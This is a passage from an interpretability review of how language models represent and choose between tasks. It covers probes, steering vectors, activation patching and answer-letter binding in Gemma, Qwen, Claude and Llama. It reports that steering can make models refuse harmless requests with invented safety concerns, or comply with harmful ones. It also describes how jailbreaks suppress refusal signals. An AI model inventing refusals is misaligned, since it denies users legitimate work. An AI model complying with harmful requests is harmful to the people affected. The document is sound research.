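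The same direction worked under six personas, moving the average choice probability from about 0.05 to 0.95. The evil persona chose a harmless task when the direction was applied to that task's tokens, so the direction does not simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

Steering only one of the two tasks was about half as effective as steering both. When both tasks were harmless, a strong enough negative push made Gemma avoid the steered task almost every time, while a positive push barely raised its chance of being chosen. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks so highly that a positive push has little room to add more. Consistent with this, positive and negative pushes had about equal effects when a harmful task was involved. Under the evil persona, which places little value on harmless tasks, a positive push on a harmless task also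 raised the chance of choosing it above 0.7.

But the direction might instead mark a task as objectionable, and a negative push might make an ordinary request look unsafe. Steering during open-ended replies gives this some support. With a negative push, Gemma refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns, and with a positive push, it complied with 65% of harmful requests instead of none. But this can't be the whole explanation, because refitting the probe without the main collection of harmful requests barely changed the direction (a cosine of 0.96, where 1 means identical), and the cheese results don't involve harm.

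The one-sided results also test the value-first account, on which the signal at the first option should matter by itself. Gilg and colleagues pooled the two slots, but their results still allow a partial test. If a negative push worked in only one slot, the steered task would still win about a quarter of the time overall. For harmless pairs its chance fell to nearly zero, so the push must also work in the first slot, which the network processes before it reaches the alternative. This contradicts the late-evaluation account's prediction of a weak effect at the option tokens, at least for steering of this strength.

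In a separate experiment, the effect of a push depended on which words received it. The experiment used long prompts that hid an ethical problem in a routine request, such as a finance chief's email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, along with a harmless version of each prompt. A negative push on the passage that replaced the problem made Gemma raise ethical objections to 49% of the harmless versions, compared with 2% for a push on a neutral passage of similar length. The choice experiment would benefit from the same control.

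### Where reading and steering work best

Gilg and colleagues repeated the steering at 20 layers, each time with a probe trained at that layer. The effect rose sharply at layer 17, peaked at layer 23, was mostly confined to layers 17 to 26, and collapsed above layer 35. Probes worked across a much wider range of layers than steering did. They already reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2, performed best at layer 32 at the end-of-turn token, and lost accuracy only slowly up to layer 59.

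Steering at the option tokens stops working in late layers because any edit there must come early enough for later layers to carry it to the tokens where the model makes its choice. Comparing the reading and steering figures is also a little unfair, because the reading figures come from the end-of-turn token and the steering figures from the earlier task tokens, and information should arrive later at the later token. Gilg and colleagues could reverse choices by patching the end-of-turn token in layers 28 to 34, just after the steering window.

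The reason for the early limit is less obvious. Adding a vector at layer 10 doesn't work, even though the vector stays in the residual stream through layer 23 unless something removes it. The vector may point in the wrong direction. The directions that probes find up to layer 17 are nearly at right angles to those from layer 29 onwards, so adding an early direction may have little effect on the layers that use value. Adding the layer-23 direction at layer 10 would test whether the problem is the layer or the direction.

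### Emotion vectors in Claude

A second experiment used directions computed without using the model's choices. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. The vector for "blissful" is the average activation over the blissful stories minus the average over all emotions, with the components that vary most in neutral text removed.

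The researchers then asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, labelled (A) and (B), from a list of 64 that ranged from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people. They compared the logits of the two letters for all 4,032 ordered pairs and summarised the results as Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. In a separate prompt, they asked how Claude would feel about each activity and read the emotion vectors at the activity's tokens. The "blissful" readings correlated with Elo at 0.71 and the "hostile" readings at −0.74.

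The steering test applied emotion vectors to half of the activities and left the other 32 alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, these shifts would change an even chance of being preferred to 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the shift correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion had predicted preference before steering. All 35 vectors were applied at the same strength, which rules out a generic effect of disturbing the option. The 35 results aren't fully independent, though, because the vectors differ largely in how pleasant the emotion is.

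An appendix repeats both measurements across layers for "blissful" and "hostile". The correlation with preference was about the same at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Both measurements used the activity tokens, so a difference in token position cannot explain this gap, as it could in Gemma. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers may attend to the preferred option because of the emotional signal at its tokens. This would be the collecting step of the value-first account, but they have not identified such heads.

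The main problem is that Sofroniew and colleagues steered much more strongly, using 0.5 of a typical vector's length across several layers, compared with 0.06 at one layer in Gemma. They also asked Claude to describe the activities under steering. When steered toward "blissful" at 0.3, Claude called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity", so it still recognized what the activity was. At 0.5, the strength used in the choice experiment, it talked about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned the fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from replacing the option with a nicer one, which value steering was supposed to avoid.

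For unsteered activities, the readings along the "blissful" vector range from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are cosines, as in the paper's other plots, the activities differ along this vector by at most about 6% of an activation's length, and a 50% push is almost nine times that range.

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The correlations held up well, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile", but the steering results did not. Steering with "content" lowered the steered activities' Elo scores by 4.6 points, steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7, and only three of 35 emotions shifted preferences in the expected direction. The steering effects still followed a very orderly pattern, with a correlation of −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude.

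Hong thinks that pleasant emotions make Llama reject unsafe activities more firmly, which lowers the average. Consistent with this, an earlier run without the unsafe and misaligned activities gave a small shift in the expected direction. Hong attributes the small size of the effects to Llama's weaker preferences, citing scores that span about 690 points in Llama and 2,500 in Claude. These figures are not comparable, because the first is the distance between category averages and the second is the distance between single activities. Measured the same way, Claude's range is only about twice as wide, which cannot explain effects some 50 times smaller.

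The choice of layer is a more likely cause. Hong steered only at layer 21 of 32, two thirds of the way through. Sofroniew and colleagues used that depth for most of their paper but switched to the middle layers for preferences, where their steering worked. The reproduction therefore supports the claim that emotion directions predict preference, but does not settle whether steering works in Llama.

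### Removing the direction changes almost nothing

To test whether the value direction normally carries the choice, Gilg and colleagues removed each token vector's component along it, $h \leftarrow h - (\hat{w}^\top h)\,\hat{w}$, and asked Gemma to choose again. The most frequent answer out of three samples stayed the same for 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering is strongest. When they removed a random direction instead, the answer stayed the same for only 75% to 97% of pairs.

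So the direction can change the choice but seems hardly necessary for it. Gilg and colleagues have some evidence for their preferred explanation, which is redundancy: other directions carry enough information for the model to choose without this one. They removed the direction from stored activations at layer 32, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that probe's direction too, and repeated the process. Prediction got only slightly worse on familiar topics but collapsed on new ones after the first removal, which suggests that the remaining directions encode facts about particular topics. If those directions keep Gemma's choices stable, the model may be choosing largely from descriptions, which is closer to the late-evaluation account than the steering result suggests.

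Gilg and colleagues also consider that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to affect choices, whichever direction it is. However, deleting a single random direction changed choices in up to a quarter of pairs, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. It is unclear why deleting a random direction should have a larger effect than deleting the value direction. Deletion also removes anything all prompts share along a direction, so deleting the random directions may have removed something useful but unrelated to value. A fairer control would match the directions by how much the activations vary along them.

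Agreement is also a coarse measure because, like a flip rate, it changes only when a choice reverses. The direction could contribute to most choices but decide few of them. This would explain both results if the natural difference between two tasks along the direction is small, so that removing it has little effect, while steering makes it large enough to override the other influences on the choice.

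A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. If a vector's length were spread evenly over 5,376 directions, its component along each would be about 1.4% of that length. Steering at 0.06 opens a gap of 12% of the length between the two tasks, almost nine times as much. Residual vectors are far from evenly spread, so 1.4% is only a rough reference point. It would be easy to measure how far ordinary tasks differ along $\hat{w}$ at their own tokens in a choice prompt, and that difference matters more than this estimate.

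### Steering barely works on Qwen

Gilg and colleagues could predict utilities better in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma, but they were much less able to steer its choices. At the layers they compared, the probe's correlation was 0.946 in Qwen and 0.874 in Gemma, while the swing in the chance of choosing the steered task was 0.06 in Qwen and 0.94 in Gemma. The swing in Qwen never exceeded 0.17, even when they increased the steering strength to $c = 2$, twice the length of a typical vector.

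Gilg and colleagues suspect that the architecture of Qwen-3.5-122B is the obstacle to steering it. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer holds many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Steering along one direction may change the routing as well as the signal, and Gilg and colleagues cite other work in which steering recovered once it took the routing into account. They also cite a 2025 study that steered choices along a similar direction in Qwen2.5-14B, which has no experts, so the obstacle is probably not the Qwen family. Their own data don't isolate the effect of routing, but repeating the test with each token's experts held fixed would do so.

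A simpler possibility is that the Qwen pilot steered at the wrong layers. Steering worked in Gemma at layers 17 to 26 of 62, about 27% to 42% of the network's depth. The six layers tested in Qwen are at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%, so none is in that range. The test of larger strengths used the layer at 79%, and Gemma stopped responding well before that depth. The pilot shows that the best layer for reading is a bad layer for steering, as in Gemma. Because it tested no layers in Gemma's range and used only ten pairs, it is weak evidence that Qwen's choices do not depend on value at the option tokens.

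### Steering through unused pathways

Steering can also succeed by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when one patches a single direction instead of a whole vector. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patch replaces only the amount along $v$:

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h^{\text{recipient}} + \left(v^\top h^{\text{donor}} - v^\top h^{\text{recipient}}\right)v$$

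Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third value contributes to this output. The first is disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

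Patching along the direction halfway between the first two, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with an input of 5 as the donor and 1 as the recipient, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which matches the donor's output even though the third value, which normally carries the number, hasn't changed. The patched direction correlates with the input through its disconnected part and changes the output through its dormant part.

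Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small when it had to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the other name in the sentence. Patching a direction inside one MLP layer cut the model's logit difference between the names by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% without the direction's disconnected part. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the difference. Patching a direction in the residual stream cut it by 140.7%, enough to reverse its sign, and by 127.5% without the disconnected part. They conclude that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. This is reassuring for value steering, which acts there.

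Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute that this is a problem and regard such directions as discoveries about how the network represents things. They note that the MLP patch reversed at most 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. They also test $h_3$, the value that carries the number, by dropping the disconnected part. They calculate that the output then reaches only 1.8 instead of 5, so a faithful direction fails the test.

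That calculation depends on how the direction is scaled. Dropping part of the direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patch along the shortened vector. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, patching along it gives an output of 5, and the faithful direction passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction in $h$. So neither scaling lets the test single out the misleading direction in this example. The test is more informative in GPT-2.

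For Gemma, the value direction could combine two parts. One would track utility but have no effect on later computation, and the other would affect the choice but normally stay constant at the option tokens. Steering would then work through the second part, and deleting the direction would leave most choices unchanged, as it did. The training method makes this less likely, because a regularised regression like the one used gives almost no weight to directions that do not vary in its training data. But those data came from the end-of-turn token, and a direction can vary there while staying constant at the option tokens.

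The random-direction control does little to rule out a dormant pathway. It shows that a push of that size generally doesn't change Gemma's choices, but only a push in a particular direction would activate a dormant pathway, and a random push would almost never be in that direction.

### Leaving the normal range

The wider concern is that interventions create states the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain this geometrically. If the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the horizontal coordinate of one state at the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can give a state $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. They found such departures in language models with three common intervention methods. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect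 later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, but the harm depends on the claim being made. An unnatural pathway is good enough for controlling Gemma's choices, but it undermines the claim that Gemma chooses this way by itself.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism are the ones furthest from normal activations. It planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so behaviour does not change, and switching them off reveals which interventions relied on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than those that did not rely on one. Distance to the nearest natural activation therefore did worse than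 chance at identifying them, with AUROC scores between 0.21 and 0.46.

Liu and Chen got better results from a check further downstream. They reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This caught most of the planted pathways that drive individual neurons outside their range, with scores of 0.82 or more, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

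How often this happens in unmodified models seems to vary. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task when the researchers searched for a direction that works but excluded those that normally carry the answer. The risk comes from searching for whatever changes the output. Gilg and colleagues instead fitted their direction to utilities, which is in its favour, though they chose the layer by how well steering worked. Repeating their steering with the later neurons held within their normal range would directly test whether it depends on out-of-range neurons.

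### A patch that would test the normal role

To test whether value at the option tokens normally affects the choice, an experiment has to change that value by a natural amount without changing the options. Prompts that state a preference make this possible, and Gilg and colleagues already have suitable ones. For example, the recipient prompt could open with "You love fiction; you find mathematics tedious" and the donor prompt with "You love mathematics; you find fiction tedious". Both would then offer the lighthouse story and the proof in the same slots. The model would pick the story in the recipient run and the proof in the donor run.

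The patch copies the donor's states at the tokens of both options into the recipient, across the whole steering window. Each task's description is the same in both runs, so the descriptions cannot explain a flip. Later tokens can still attend to the recipient's opening line, so a model that evaluates the options only at later tokens should still choose the story. Two narrower patches would then show how the option tokens represent the value. One copies only the component along the value direction, using the formula for patching along $v$, and the other copies everything except that component.

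| Copied at the option tokens | If the value direction carries the choice | If many directions carry it | If the model evaluates at the turn boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | Flips to the proof | Flips to the proof | Stays with the story |
| Only the value component | Flips to the proof | Moves slightly, if at all | Stays with the story |
| Everything except the value component | Stays with the story | Flips to the proof | Stays with the story |

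The results would probably be less clear-cut than the table, so recovery would be a better measure than flips. Even if the top row showed a flip, the option tokens might contain only a copy of the opening line, such as "mathematics is wanted here", which later tokens use to evaluate the options. Copying only the value component makes that less likely. It also avoids the unusually large changes made in the steering experiments, because the amount it inserts occurred in a real run. It still combines parts of two runs in one vector, so it would need the same check on the later neurons.

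## The choice held at the end of the user's message

Steering at the option tokens has little effect on Gemma-3-27B after layer 26, so information about the choice has probably reached later tokens by then. Gilg and colleagues tested one of these, the end-of-turn token that closes the user's message. When they copied its state from a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time. They call the evidence tentative. The effect looks solid, but their account of what the copied state contains doesn't fit the design of the experiment.

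### Copying the token between two orders

Gilg and colleagues took 100 tasks from across the range of fitted utilities and formed all 4,950 possible pairs. They ran each pair in both orders, copied the end-of-turn state from one run into the other and checked whether Gemma's choice changed. They used each order as the recipient in turn, with five trials per order.

Gilg and colleagues patch two tokens, the end-of-turn token and the newline that immediately follows it in Gemma's chat format. In a pilot, the newline had no effect by itself, and the effect disappeared when they left the end-of-turn token out of the patch. The answer position is a different newline a few tokens later, so even an all-layer patch does not simply copy the donor's output.

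Patching all layers at once changed the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 recipient prompts. (The full set would be 9,900. Gilg and colleagues list unreadable answers and ambiguous baselines as exclusions, but these explain less than half of the gap.)

Taken alone, 56.9% is not impressive. If the patch had wiped out Gemma's preference and left it guessing, half of the choices would have changed anyway. The results for single layers are more convincing. Gilg and colleagues patched one layer at a time on 932 prompts per layer:

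| Layer patched | Share of choices that changed |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 | Near zero |
| 25 to 27 | Rising |
| 28 to 34 | Above half |
| 35 and later | Near zero |

The plotted results start at layer 25, so the first row is based on a sentence in the text. Copying a state at layer 35 changes almost nothing, even though that state is just as foreign to the recipient as one copied at layer 34. General damage from copying would not produce such a narrow window. Patching one layer inside the window works about as well as patching all layers, so the information at the token before layer 28 adds little.

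### What the sudden drop shows

The start of the window shows roughly the layer at which the choice becomes available at the end-of-turn token. When the donor's state is copied before layer 25, either it does not yet contain the choice, or later layers read the recipient's option tokens again and overwrite it. From layer 28, the copied state persists. This fits the steering results, since the window starts just as steering at the option tokens loses most of its effect.

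The drop at layer 35 shows when later tokens have finished using the state. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the reading could happen anywhere from layer 28 to layer 34 and is over by layer 35. The drop seems to allow a narrower conclusion. After a patch at layer 34, later tokens can read the donor's state from layer 35 onwards. After a patch at layer 35, they can read it only from layer 36 onwards. The main difference between the two patches is therefore what attention collects in layer 35, and that difference separates a majority of flips from almost none. (If the numbering refers to the state that enters a layer, the decisive layer is 34.)

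If later tokens read from the end-of-turn token evenly across the window of layers, the patch's effect should fade across that window, because a patch at layer 33 would come too late to change most of what they read. A flip rate can hide some of this fading. Measuring recovery at each layer would show whether the drop is as steep as it looks, as would a patch that changes only what later tokens read from the end-of-turn token in layer 35.

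In many of the more than 25 layers after the drop, probes can still predict utilities from Gemma's end-of-turn token, but changing that token no longer affects the choice. Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which boundary token affects the choice. On Gemma, the correlations for probes at the end-of-turn token, the role token and the final newline differ by less than 0.01. Probes that use the average over a task's own tokens do visibly worse. These figures again come from prompts with a single task, so they can't show where Gemma holds a choice between two.

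### New tasks and new labels

What the copied state contains is harder to establish. It could mean "the second slot", "the story" or both. To separate these, Gilg and colleagues took 200 of the ordered prompts as sources and patched all layers again, but varied the recipient:

- With the same two tasks, 84% of choices flipped.
- With the labels changed from Task A and Task B to Task 1 and Task 2, 75% flipped.
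- With both tasks replaced by unrelated ones, 31% flipped.

Two further conditions replaced only one of the tasks and gave rates in between. Each condition had between 189 and 395 usable prompts.

Gilg and colleagues infer that the state has two components. A slot component makes the model pick whatever is in a certain position. It accounts for the 31%, since it can work on tasks that were not in the donor. A task component accounts for the other 53 points and works only if the donor's preferred task is available. With the original tasks, they write, the two components "agree", which makes the flip reliable.

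The label result is the easiest to interpret. A recipient with options 1 and 2 has no option B, so a state that meant only "answer B" should have lost most of its effect. It didn't, so the copied state seems to represent the choice in a form that doesn't depend on the letter, though the model might represent both "B" and "2" as the second label.

But an order swap puts the donor's chosen task in the opposite slot in the recipient, so the two cues point to different choices. At most one of them can have produced the flip.

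### What counts as a flip

To tell which cue produced the flips, we need to know what Gilg and colleagues counted as a flip. They introduce the test with the tasks in the order AB for the recipient and BA for the donor, and say the end-of-turn state carried the choice if the model "now picks B (the donor's preferred task)". They don't define a flip any further, so it could mean any change from the recipient's original choice, or only a change to the task the donor chose.

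Suppose first that any change of choice counts as a flip, and that Gemma prefers the same task in both orders. With the same two tasks, a slot signal would flip every choice and a task signal would flip none. Under this definition, the 84% flip rate is evidence for a slot signal strong enough to override any task signal in the same state.

The 31% also needs to be read differently, because even a perfect slot signal would flip only about 50% of choices when both tasks are new. In about half of those prompts, Gemma's own choice will already be in the donor's slot, so a slot signal would not change it. The table gives the expected flip rates for a perfect signal of each kind, assuming that the replacement tasks are drawn at random and that preferences are stable.

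| Recipient | Slot signal only | Task signal only | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, opposite order | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Same tasks, new labels | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| One task replaced | 67% | 0% or 33% | Between 31% and 84% |
| Both tasks replaced | 50% | 0% | 31% |

The 67% is the share of cases in which Gemma's own choice is in the slot opposite the donor's, so the signal can flip it. If the donor chose the story over the proof and a random task replaces the proof, Gemma will prefer the story two times out of three. If the random task replaces the story instead, it will beat the proof equally often, because the proof lost the original pair. The task signal could flip the remaining third when the proof is replaced, by returning the choice to the story, but none of it when the story is replaced, because the story is no longer an option.

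A slot signal alone would therefore produce the falling pattern that Gilg and colleagues attribute to a task component. If the signal flips the choice in 84% of the prompts where it could, it should flip about 42% when both tasks are new. The reported figure is 31%, and with 189 prompts its 95% interval would run from roughly 25% to 38%, so something besides the slot may matter. But the slot signal leaves only about 11 points of the 53-point drop unexplained. The new pairs might have involved stronger preferences, for example, or the signal might work less well when the descriptions around it don't match.

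Some of the 31% could also be disruption. Deleting a single random direction changed up to a quarter of Gemma's choices in the removal experiment, and inserting an end-of-turn state from an unrelated prompt is a larger change. The existing data could separate the two explanations, because a slot signal should flip choices only where the donor's and recipient's original choices were in different slots, while disruption should also flip some where they were in the same slot.

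Now suppose that only a change to the donor's chosen task counts as a flip, as the paper's sentence literally describes. With the same two tasks, the recipient can change to the donor's task only if it chose the other one before, so Gemma's choice must have depended on the order of the tasks. A slot signal would not change such a choice. The 84% would then be strong evidence for a task signal, and the 75% would show that this signal persists with new labels.

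But this definition has two problems. When both tasks are new, the donor's task isn't an option, so the 31% would have to measure something else, and subtracting it from 84% would be meaningless. The definition also requires Gemma's choice to depend on task order in at least 56.9% of prompts over the full set. The tasks span the whole range of utilities, so many pairs contain a high-utility task and a very low-utility one, and order is unlikely to have decided most of those.

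Counting any change is therefore the more plausible definition, and under that definition the results support a slot signal and give little support to a task signal. A slot signal need not be a stored decision, because the end-of-turn token might instead hold a value for each slot, such as "first option poor, second option good", with the comparison made at a later token. Copying those two values would flip the same choices as copying a decision.

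### Why the two flip rates differ

The 84% and 56.9% figures both come from patching all layers between opposite orders of the same tasks. Chance can't explain the difference, because even with 189 prompts the interval around 84% is only about 78% to 89%. The likely cause is how Gilg and colleagues chose the 200 source prompts, but they give no selection rule.

They may have chosen pairs on which Gemma had a stable preference, the only ones that a slot signal can flip. If the signal flipped 84% of the stable prompts and none of the others, an overall rate of 56.9% would mean that about 68% of prompts were stable. That would imply a sizeable but plausible position bias, and it would explain both figures.

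Another is that the 200 prompts came from those that had flipped in the first experiment. The second experiment would then mostly measure whether the same flips happen again, so a high rate would be unsurprising. Selecting prompts this way would also weaken the case against disruption, because a disrupted model that always chose the first option would flip every prompt on which it had originally chosen the second, and would do so again when retested.

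Splitting the full set by whether Gemma chose the same task in both orders would decide between these explanations. It would also settle, without new runs, whether the signal is for the slot or the task, since flips should appear in the stable group if it is for the slot and in the group where Gemma's choice changed if it is for the task.

### The same handoff in rhymes, but in few models

Gilg and colleagues report this patching experiment only for Gemma-3-27B. The closest comparison across models is the rhyme experiment by Ma and Rui, in which the newline after the first line of a couplet takes over from the rhyming word around layer 30. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Patching the newline at all layers produced the donor's rhyme in 67% of completions for Gemma-3-27B and 0% to 7% for the other 13 models.

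In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, patching the newline had no effect, while patching the rhyming word worked 90% of the time, so the exception doesn't cover the whole Gemma family. Size doesn't explain it either, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama behaved like the smaller models. Ma and Rui cite one other case, in which Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of a similar move to the newline in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

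In Gemma-3-27B, the move from the rhyming word to the newline depends on a few attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, three of them place at least 95% of their attention on the rhyming word. To isolate this route, Ma and Rui replaced only the state at the rhyming word, recorded the heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unpatched run. The outputs of five heads produced the donor's rhyme in 57% of completions, 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did MLPs at the newline.

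The layers closely match those in the choice experiment. The end-of-turn patch reaches its full effect at layer 28, the first layer with rhyme heads, and the rhyme effect peaks at layer 33. Gemma may have heads in these layers that move information needed for the upcoming text onto a nearby punctuation or boundary token. Patching the same five heads at the end-of-turn token in an order swap would test this directly. If these heads also carry the choice, storing it at that token is probably specific to Gemma, and we should not expect the same result in Qwen or Llama.

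Storage at the turn boundary may, however, be common, even in models that do nothing similar at a line break in a poem. During post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, every chat model learns to begin its replies after the same few special tokens. In a forum comment, Gilg, who posts as gilg_oscar, raises the possibility that post-training also teaches models to gather information at these tokens. The rhyme results can't rule this out, because the newline in a couplet is ordinary text and doesn't mark a change of speaker.

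### Harmfulness before the boundary, refusal after it

Evidence from other models concerns a different decision, whether to refuse a request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The last token of the prompt comes after the special tokens that close the user's turn, so it is the answer position.

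Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by studying two kinds of mistake, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They compared the activations for these mistakes with two clusters, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. At the last instruction token, each kind of mistake was closer to the cluster with the same harmfulness, but at the end of the prompt it was closer to the cluster where the model had responded the same way. Among the special tokens and the last few tokens of the instruction, the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake were grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

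Clusters don't show what a model uses. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge another explanation for the result at the second position: the model might still represent harmfulness at the end of the prompt but have misclassified these particular requests. They therefore extracted a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, and used both for steering. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

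Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so we can't distinguish the two by whether it refuses. Zhao and colleagues separated them by appending a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction seems to change how the model judges the request, and the refusal direction makes it produce words of refusal.

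This resembles the division suggested by the Gemma experiments, with an evaluation at the content and a decision at the boundary. The evaluation and the decision can conflict, since some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. On prompts that tried to persuade Qwen2 to comply, a detector based on the harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe requests.

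Refusal is only loosely parallel to a choice between two tasks, because it involves a single request and the model has nothing to compare. Zhao and colleagues also found refusal at the answer position, where the last layers of any model have to encode the first word of the reply. Sorting by refusal is therefore partly guaranteed there. Gemma's end-of-turn token comes several tokens earlier and does not have to encode that word.

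The models refuse far fewer harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues remove the boundary tokens from the prompt, which is better evidence that these tokens help determine whether a model refuses. But without them, a model may no longer recognise that the user has finished, and may continue the request instead of replying to it. Patching end-of-turn activations between a refused request and an accepted one would keep the format intact and make the test on Llama and Qwen much more like the one on Gemma.

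## From the chosen option to the answer letter

A model can choose the lighthouse story and still give the wrong answer, because it also has to output the letter that stands for the story. Only the prompt sets which letter that is, so the network has to link the story to its letter while processing the prompt. Linking an option's content to its label is called binding.

Most of the evidence on binding comes from multiple-choice questions with a correct answer, where a model can choose the right option but fail to give its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on exam questions with four options. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% when graded on the letter, which is about chance, and 32% when graded on the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% and 65%. The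 smaller models were also at chance when asked which option matched a given word, a task that needs no knowledge. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* shows the skill appearing during training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model went from near chance to near 100% at giving the letter of a colour stated in the question.

Fully trained models can lose the skill again when the labels are unusual. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes questions such as "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" with four colours to choose from. Gemma-2-2B got 98% right with the labels 1 to 4 but only 70% with random letters such as E, Z, F and L. Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 100% to 52%. The colours were just as easy to pick in both versions, so the errors presumably come from naming the label of the chosen colour.

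### A flip that changes only the name

Two prompts, a recipient and a donor, differ only in the letters that label their options. The story comes first in both, but it is option A in the recipient and option B in the donor. The model prefers the story, so it answers "A" to the recipient and "B" to the donor.

We now copy the donor's state at the answer position into the recipient. Copying it at a middle layer leaves the answer as "A", but copying it at a late layer changes the answer to "B". The model chose the story in both runs. The late state contained a letter, and the recipient's last layers output that letter regardless of which task it stood for. Because "B" is the proof in the recipient, anyone counting flips would wrongly conclude that the patch made the model choose the proof over the story.

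Copying the middle-layer state left the answer unchanged, but this result is ambiguous. The state may have contained "first option", which refers to the story in both prompts, or it may not have contained a choice yet.

A four-option example from *MIB* separates the letter from the list position. The recipient prompt lists gray, black, white and pink under the letters A to D, and the answer is "D". The donor prompt lists gray, black, pink and white under E, Z, F and L, and the answer is "F". If the copied state encodes "third option", the model should answer "C" on the recipient prompt. If it encodes the letter, the model should answer "F", which isn't one of the recipient's labels. If it encodes "pink", or has no effect, the answer should stay "D".

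### Letter heads and list-position pointers

Lieberum and colleagues found 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs in Chinchilla 70B that together account for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter's score at the last token. Some of these heads, which they call correct letter heads, attend from the last token to the label of the correct option and copy its letter.

A label comes before the text it stands for, so the state at the letter "B" can't contain anything about what option B offers. The letter heads therefore need other information about which label to attend to. In Chinchilla, much of it comes from other heads, called content gatherers, which attend to the end of the correct option's text and pass information to the last token. So the network identifies the correct content before it retrieves the letter.

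Each letter comes before the task it labels, just as the name comes before the food in "Ann loves pie". In that sentence, the network can't copy "pie" back to the token for "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that to answer "Who loves pie?", the network must therefore first retrieve a pointer and then use it to reach the name. Finding the letter for a chosen task presents the same problem.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the pointer in Chinchilla meant "Nth item in a list". They compressed the queries and keys of the letter heads to three dimensions, which did not reduce performance on ordinary questions. When they then replaced the labels with random capital letters, the compressed heads still recovered a third to a half of the loss (the measure of how badly the model predicts the correct letter). The pointer therefore depends partly on list position and partly on the specific letters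 A, B, C and D.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* found a similar division between layers when it patched only the last token. In Olmo, a donor with the correct answer in another slot took effect at layer 24, largely through a single attention head. When the donor used other labels, the key layer was 29. The paper suggests that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 the label at that position. With the labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first raised the scores of A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right letter only at layer 29.

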